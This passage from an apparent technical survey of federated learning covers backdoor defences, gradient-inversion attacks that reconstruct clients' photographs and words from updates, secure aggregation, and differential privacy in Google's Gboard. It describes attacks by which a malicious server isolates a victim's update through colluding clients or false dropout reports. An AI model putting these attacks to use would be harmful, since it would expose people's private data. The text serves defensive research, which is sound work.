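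Noise disturbs even backdoors that honest training does not affect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small amount of noise reduced the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13, and that of their more durable one from 70 to 41. They suggest that noise makes less difference to the ordinary backdoor because honest updates already disturb it. But noise also harms what the model learns from rare honest data. Wang and colleagues found that more noise reduced accuracy on the correctly labelled unusual planes by more than it reduced overall accuracy.

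A server can also look for suspicious updates instead of limiting every update. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, blocked Wang and colleagues' data-poisoning attack, which used photographs of planes, but it also rejected every update from ten honest clients who had correctly labelled pictures of the same planes. Attackers who control their updates can train them to look normal, and Krum may even select one that is close to the current model.

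*FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to reduce the harm from false alarms. It compares clients' models in the layers where a backdoor is most likely to show. If a model looks suspicious, FedSurrogate replaces only those layers with the same layers from a similar, trusted client and keeps the rest. *FAROS* (2026), another defence, assumes that most of the clients sampled in every round are honest, which small samples cannot guarantee.

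Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot inspect individual updates or compute their median or trimmed mean. Zhang and colleagues say that deployed systems do not use detection methods for this reason. *BackFed* assumes that the server can see every update. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from clipping the norms of individual updates, and a malicious client can ignore an instruction to clip its own. Clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are within the norm limit, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem. The server can still add noise to the sum, but without an enforced limit an attacker can send an update large enough to overwhelm the noise.

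## What updates reveal about clients' data

A client computes its update from its own data, so an observer can sometimes recover the data from the update. The observer may be the server or an eavesdropper who reads its traffic. Most studies assume an honest-but-curious server, which runs the algorithm correctly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

### Reading words from an update

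Suppose a spam filter has one parameter $w_j$ for each word j in its vocabulary. It adds up $w_jc_j$ over all the words, where $c_j$ is the number of times word j occurs in a message, and converts the total into a probability p that the message is spam. If y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_j$ is $(p-y)\,c_j$.

For the harmless message "meet at the clinic at noon", the filter gives p = 0.7. The gradient is 1.4 for "at", 0.7 for "meet", "the", "clinic" and "noon", and zero for every other word. It therefore reveals to the server which words the client typed and how often, but not their order.

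Taking more local steps does not hide the word counts. After K steps on this message, each $w_j$ has moved by $-\eta c_j$ times the sum of K prediction errors, so the update is still proportional to the word counts. Training on many messages mixes their counts, but the update is still exactly zero for words the client never typed.

McMahan and colleagues described this leak in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated averaging. They considered a network such as a CNN a harder target, because every example affects most of its parameters and the update sums many gradients, but they noted that attacks were still possible.

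### Reconstructing images after many local steps

An observer can try to reconstruct a client's images by starting with random ones, computing the update they would have produced, and adjusting them until it matches the real update. With one local step (K = 1), the update is −η times a single gradient at $x^t$, a model the server knows. Other attacks solve for the data directly. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from one such gradient, without tampering with the model.

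With more local steps, the update adds up gradients from K successive models, but the observer knows only the models before and after local training, not the intermediate models or which images were in each batch. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) simulate the client's entire local training on the candidate images. They also use the fact that each epoch contains the same images, whatever their order. The table compares their attack with one that treats the whole update as a single gradient. Each client had 50 images, and the attacks also had to infer the labels.

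| K | Epochs | Batch size | Characters: single gradient | Characters: simulation | Photographs: single gradient | Photographs: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 35.7% | 37.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 12.5% | 51.9% | 0.8% | 46.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10.6% | 55.0% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 7.2% | 48.5% | 0.6% | 46.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 4.7% | 21.4% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

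The percentages are the shares of images recovered with a typical pixel error of at most about a tenth of the brightness range. More local steps appear to protect the client well against the older attack, but going from 10 steps to 50 makes the client more exposed to the simulation, probably because the update then contains several traces of each image. Recovery falls at 500 steps, but that setting also uses batches of one image, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

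The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the batch size and the number of epochs, and the networks were small and untrained. When the attacker also knew how many images each class had, it recovered 65.5% of the characters in the first round of training but only 38.4% in the eleventh. For 100 clients with K = 100, simulation took 4.25 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for the single-gradient attack.

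Newer attacks avoid replaying every step. *NL-SME* (2025) needs only two gradient evaluations per adjustment, however many steps the client took. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) draw a smooth curve between the two known models, compute gradients at seven points along it, and match the weighted average of those gradients to the update. A single point is not enough because an average of gradients need not equal any one gradient on the path. In a test on a real client's path, the best single point had about three times the mismatch of a two-point average.

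On photographs, their reconstructions had a typical pixel error of about 5% of the brightness range after 100 local steps and 7% after 250. A 2020 attack designed for single gradients had errors of about 18% and 24%. Reconstruction was harder for every method of this type when a client's images came from only a few classes. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that recovered high-quality images from a ResNet-18 update after up to 15,000 local steps.

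Local steps make the observer's calculation longer and less exact, but they do not prevent reconstruction or limit how much information the update contains. In Dimitrov and colleagues' tests, the character-recognition network has over 500,000 parameters, while a client's 50 images have 39,200 pixels in total, and the number of local steps K changes neither figure. When the learning rate η is small, the update is also close to a multiple of a single gradient.

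### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, relies on masks that cancel. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number for each parameter, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 2 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 40, clients 1 and 3 share −7, and clients 2 and 3 share 12. They send

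$$5+40-7=38,\qquad 2-40+12=-26,\qquad -1+7-12=-6 .$$

The masked values sum to 6, as do the true updates. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each masked value on its own looks completely random.

If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore divides its key into pieces and gives one to every other participant, and any group above a set size can rebuild the key. A dishonest server could remove a client's masks by falsely reporting that the client had dropped out, so each client also adds a second, private mask. The other clients help the server remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

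A sum of updates still reveals something about clients' data if it covers few clients. When Dimitrov and colleagues attacked such sums, their recovery rate for characters fell from 65.5% for one client to 42.1% for two and 29.7% for four. They describe attacks on sums over many clients as an unsolved problem.

### Comparing the sums of different rounds

Client sampling weakens this protection because the server receives sums over different groups. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and clients 1 and 2 in the next. If the clients' models hardly change between the rounds, subtracting the second sum from the first gives client 3's model. The server can also recover a single model when every group is a pair. From the sums $s_{12}$, $s_{23}$ and $s_{13}$, it can calculate client 1's model as $(s_{12}+s_{13}-s_{23})/2$.

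Each round gives the server one equation whose unknowns are the n clients' models. So and colleagues show that if the server samples a fixed fraction of the clients at random, it can very probably solve for all the models after about n rounds. This assumes that the models stay the same from round to round, since otherwise every round adds new unknowns. The assumption is roughly true near convergence or if the server keeps sending out the same model.

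With 20 hospitals, 20 rounds are enough for the general attack. But if all 20 take part in every round, the server keeps receiving the same sum and learns nothing about individual hospitals until one drops out. With a million phones, the attack needs about a million rounds, far more than any model trains for.

So and colleagues propose grouping clients into fixed batches that take part together or not at all, so the server can never isolate the sum of updates from less than a full batch. Larger batches protect better but are less often complete. If each client is unavailable 10% of the time, a batch of five is complete in 59% of rounds. Fewer clients then take part on average, which slows training, although accuracy in the paper's tests was almost the same as with random selection.

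### A server that picks the participants

A malicious server can assemble a useful group of clients instead of waiting for one to appear. If 1% of 100,000 clients secretly collude with it, those 1,000 clients are enough to fill a typical round. The server can select one victim along with colluding clients whose updates it knows, then subtract those updates from the sum to recover the victim's.

Jiang and colleagues show that a server can unmask a victim even when only a minority of participants are its accomplices. Suppose a round has 100 participants and any 70 of them can rebuild a key. With 40 accomplices, the server divides the 60 honest participants into two groups of 30. It tells one group that the victim has dropped out and the other that the victim is still participating. Each group, together with the accomplices, reaches 70, so the server can remove both of the victim's masks.

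Lotto selects clients at random instead of letting the server choose them. Each client computes a random number from its secret key and public information, takes part only if the result selects it, and attaches a proof that the other participants can check. This keeps the share of clients colluding with the server in a round close to their share of the population, so Lotto cannot help if the server controls most of the population, for instance through fake accounts. Rounds take less than 10% longer with Lotto.

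### Differential privacy for a whole client

Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum, or the finished model, reveals. Differential privacy does. Let D be the data of all clients and D′ the same data with everything from one client removed. A random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta,$$

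and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε is 0.1, a client's participation changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, apart from a small exception δ. The definition covers everything on the device, not just a single message or photograph.

FedAvg needs only small changes to satisfy it:

1. Each sampled client takes K local steps as usual.
2. It clips its update to a length of at most R, as in the defence against backdoors.
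3. The server adds up the S clipped updates. One client can change this sum by at most R.
4. The server adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation zR to every parameter and divides by S.

The noise multiplier z determines the privacy of one round. Many papers express the guarantee as zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose parameter ρ is easier to add up over rounds than ε and can be converted to it. For a single noisy sum, ρ = 1/(2z²). A client that takes part in m rounds with independent noise has a total ρ of m/(2z²).

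If the server adds the noise, clients have to trust it to do so. Each client can instead add a share of the noise before secure aggregation, but dishonest clients can leave theirs out. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 clients, with 70 taking part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of participants added no noise, ε rose from the planned 6 to 11.8.

### Amplification by sampling

If an observer cannot tell whether a client took part in a round, the round reveals less about it. Suppose each client enters the sample independently with probability q = S/n, and a round would be ε-private for a client known to be in it. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ be the probabilities of some output when the client is in the sample and when it is not. The observer sees a mixture of the two cases:

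$$(1-q)P_{\text{out}}+qP_{\text{in}}\;\le\;\big(1-q+q\,e^{\varepsilon}\big)P_{\text{out}} .$$

$P_{\text{out}}$ is also the probability if the client had no data at all, so the round is private with

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\!\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)\approx q\,\varepsilon\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon .$$

If S/n = 0.01, then ε′ is about 0.001 for ε = 0.1, 0.017 for ε = 1, and 0.91 for ε = 5, so sampling helps much less when the noise is weak.

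The benefit becomes clear only over many rounds. In 1,000 rounds with ε = 1, a client takes part ten times on average, for a total ε of 10 if the observer knows when. If the observer doesn't know, adding ε′ over all 1,000 rounds gives 17, which is no improvement. But the information leaked in different rounds partly cancels, and a standard theorem that accounts for this reduces the total to about 4, if δ may grow by 10⁻¹⁰.

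This calculation requires the sample to be random and secret, but a server normally knows who took part, even under secure aggregation. Phones are also available at predictable times, so one that charges every night may be almost certain to take part at 3 a.m. and certain not to at noon. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the server's lack of control over sampling as their reason for choosing a method that does not depend on random sampling.

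### Noise that cancels over time

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) limits the noise in the running total of all updates so far, which matters more than the noise in any one round because the model depends on that total. With independent noise in each round, the total after 1,000 rounds contains 1,000 noise terms. DP-FTRL's original form, tree aggregation, adds noise to sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds and builds every running total from these blocks, so each total contains at most ten noise terms.

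A simpler scheme shows why correlated noise works. In each round, the server adds fresh noise with variance 1 and subtracts 90% of the previous round's fresh noise. After 1,000 rounds, the total contains the latest noise in full and a tenth of each earlier one, so its variance is 1 + 999 · 0.01 ≈ 11, compared with 1,000 for independent noise. However, an observer can cancel part of the noise by combining the outputs of several rounds, which multiplies the ρ of one participation by 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3. Restoring the original privacy takes 5.3 times as much noise variance, which raises the total to 58, still 17 times lower than with independent noise.

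Matrix factorisation generalises this scheme. Let row t of a matrix X be the sum of the clipped updates in round t, and let A be the matrix of zeros and ones that turns these sums into running totals. The server factors A into BC and protects CX with independent noise Z, which gives

$$B(CX+zR\,Z)=A\,(X+zR\,C^{-1}Z).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training with correlated noise $C^{-1}Z$. In the simple scheme, $C^{-1}$ has ones on its diagonal and −0.9 just below it. More elaborate methods search for the factors that add the least noise for the same privacy.

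McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that one such method reduced ρ for a keyboard model from 0.52 with tree aggregation to 0.24, with everything else unchanged. But it works well only if engineers can predict the number of rounds and how often clients return, and it may need memory for hundreds of noise vectors as large as the model. Their method, BLT, needs about four such vectors and gives nearly the same accuracy and privacy.

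These methods require a limit on how often a client takes part and a minimum number of rounds between its turns, but the clients don't have to be sampled randomly or secretly. In the simple scheme, the privacy loss ρ from two turns far apart is 10.5 times that of one turn under independent noise. For two turns in a row it is 20 times, because their effects overlap. Many phone systems enforce the gap by making clients wait between turns.

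With n clients and S taking part per round, the server can make the gap between a client's turns as long as n/S rounds by cycling through all clients. Cho and colleagues point out that their cyclic scheme automatically meets limits on how often a client takes part. Cycling can therefore improve both privacy and convergence. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, however, the gap is at most 153 rounds, so a phone may take part 20 times in 3,000 rounds.

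### Google's keyboard

Google uses these methods for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google deployed its first model with a formal privacy guarantee, a Spanish next-word model with ρ = 0.81, in February 2022. Xu and colleagues later trained over twenty models with z = 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The table shows four of them.

| Next-word model | Phones (estimate) | Rounds | Shortest gap | Most turns per phone | ρ |
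|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

Large populations get better privacy guarantees because each phone takes part less often. For Spanish, most of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.35 comes from lengthening the timer from one day to six. The new models predicted words better than the word-frequency models they replaced in five European countries, and about as well as non-private networks in the United States, Brazil and India.

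These guarantees are still loose. For other Gboard models, Xu and colleagues convert ρ = 0.32 to ε = 5.13 and ρ = 0.89 to ε = 9.01, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. An ε of 9 allows one person's data to make some outcome about 8,000 times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and real leakage may be far smaller, but the guarantee alone does not prove that.

Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, moves training from phones to servers. Each phone uploads encrypted data that only published programs running in protected server hardware can decrypt. The server already has the data, so it can space out each phone's turns in training as evenly as possible. For an English model over 5,000 rounds, this raised the shortest gap between a phone's turns from 561 rounds to 1,822 and cut the maximum number of turns per phone from eight to three.

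In a live test, a model with ρ = 0.215 matched the production model, which had ρ = 0.641, on typing speed and corrections. By the standard conversion, ρ = 0.215 corresponds to an ε of at most about 4.7. The paper does not claim amplification by sampling, because Google can see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents. Clients now have to trust the hardware, and the paper acknowledges that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

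### How S and K affect the price of privacy

A larger S allows stronger privacy at the same accuracy, because the noise in the average is zR/S and the server can raise z in proportion to S. Xu and colleagues found similar accuracy with 500 phones and z = 0.54 as with 6,500 phones and z = 7. Raising z thirteenfold divides the ρ of each turn by about 170, but each phone takes part thirteen times as often, so its total ρ falls roughly thirteenfold.

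The number of local steps K does not directly affect the privacy guarantee, because each client clips its update only after finishing all its local steps. If more local steps reduce the number of rounds, each client takes part less often and the server can add less noise for the same guarantee. But a larger K also makes updates longer, so the server must either raise the clipping threshold R, which requires more noise, or let clipping discard part of what clients have learned.

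Near the optimum, and ignoring drift, a typical update has a length of about $\eta K\sqrt{\sigma^2/K+\zeta^2}$. If R matches this length, the privacy noise relative to the total local step ηK is

$$\frac zS\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2}.$$

More local steps reduce this until their number, K, reaches about σ²/ζ², the same threshold as for sampling noise and robust averaging. Beyond that threshold, differences between clients' data make the updates large, and the noise grows as fast as the step.

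In the earlier example with equal curvature, local steps save a great deal of communication but hardly improve accuracy at a given level of privacy. Suppose clients compute exact gradients and η = 0.1. Going from K = 1 to K = 10 cuts the number of rounds tenfold, so with independent noise, z² can also fall tenfold at the same total privacy. But the clients' updates are 6.5 times as long, so R has to rise by that factor. The final variance due to privacy noise falls by only about 8%.

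Clipping also affects clients unequally. Xu and colleagues estimated the median length of the updates to choose the clipping limit R, and a limit at the median shortens half of them. Clipping shortens the longest updates most, and these are often long because the client's data are unusual or plentiful.
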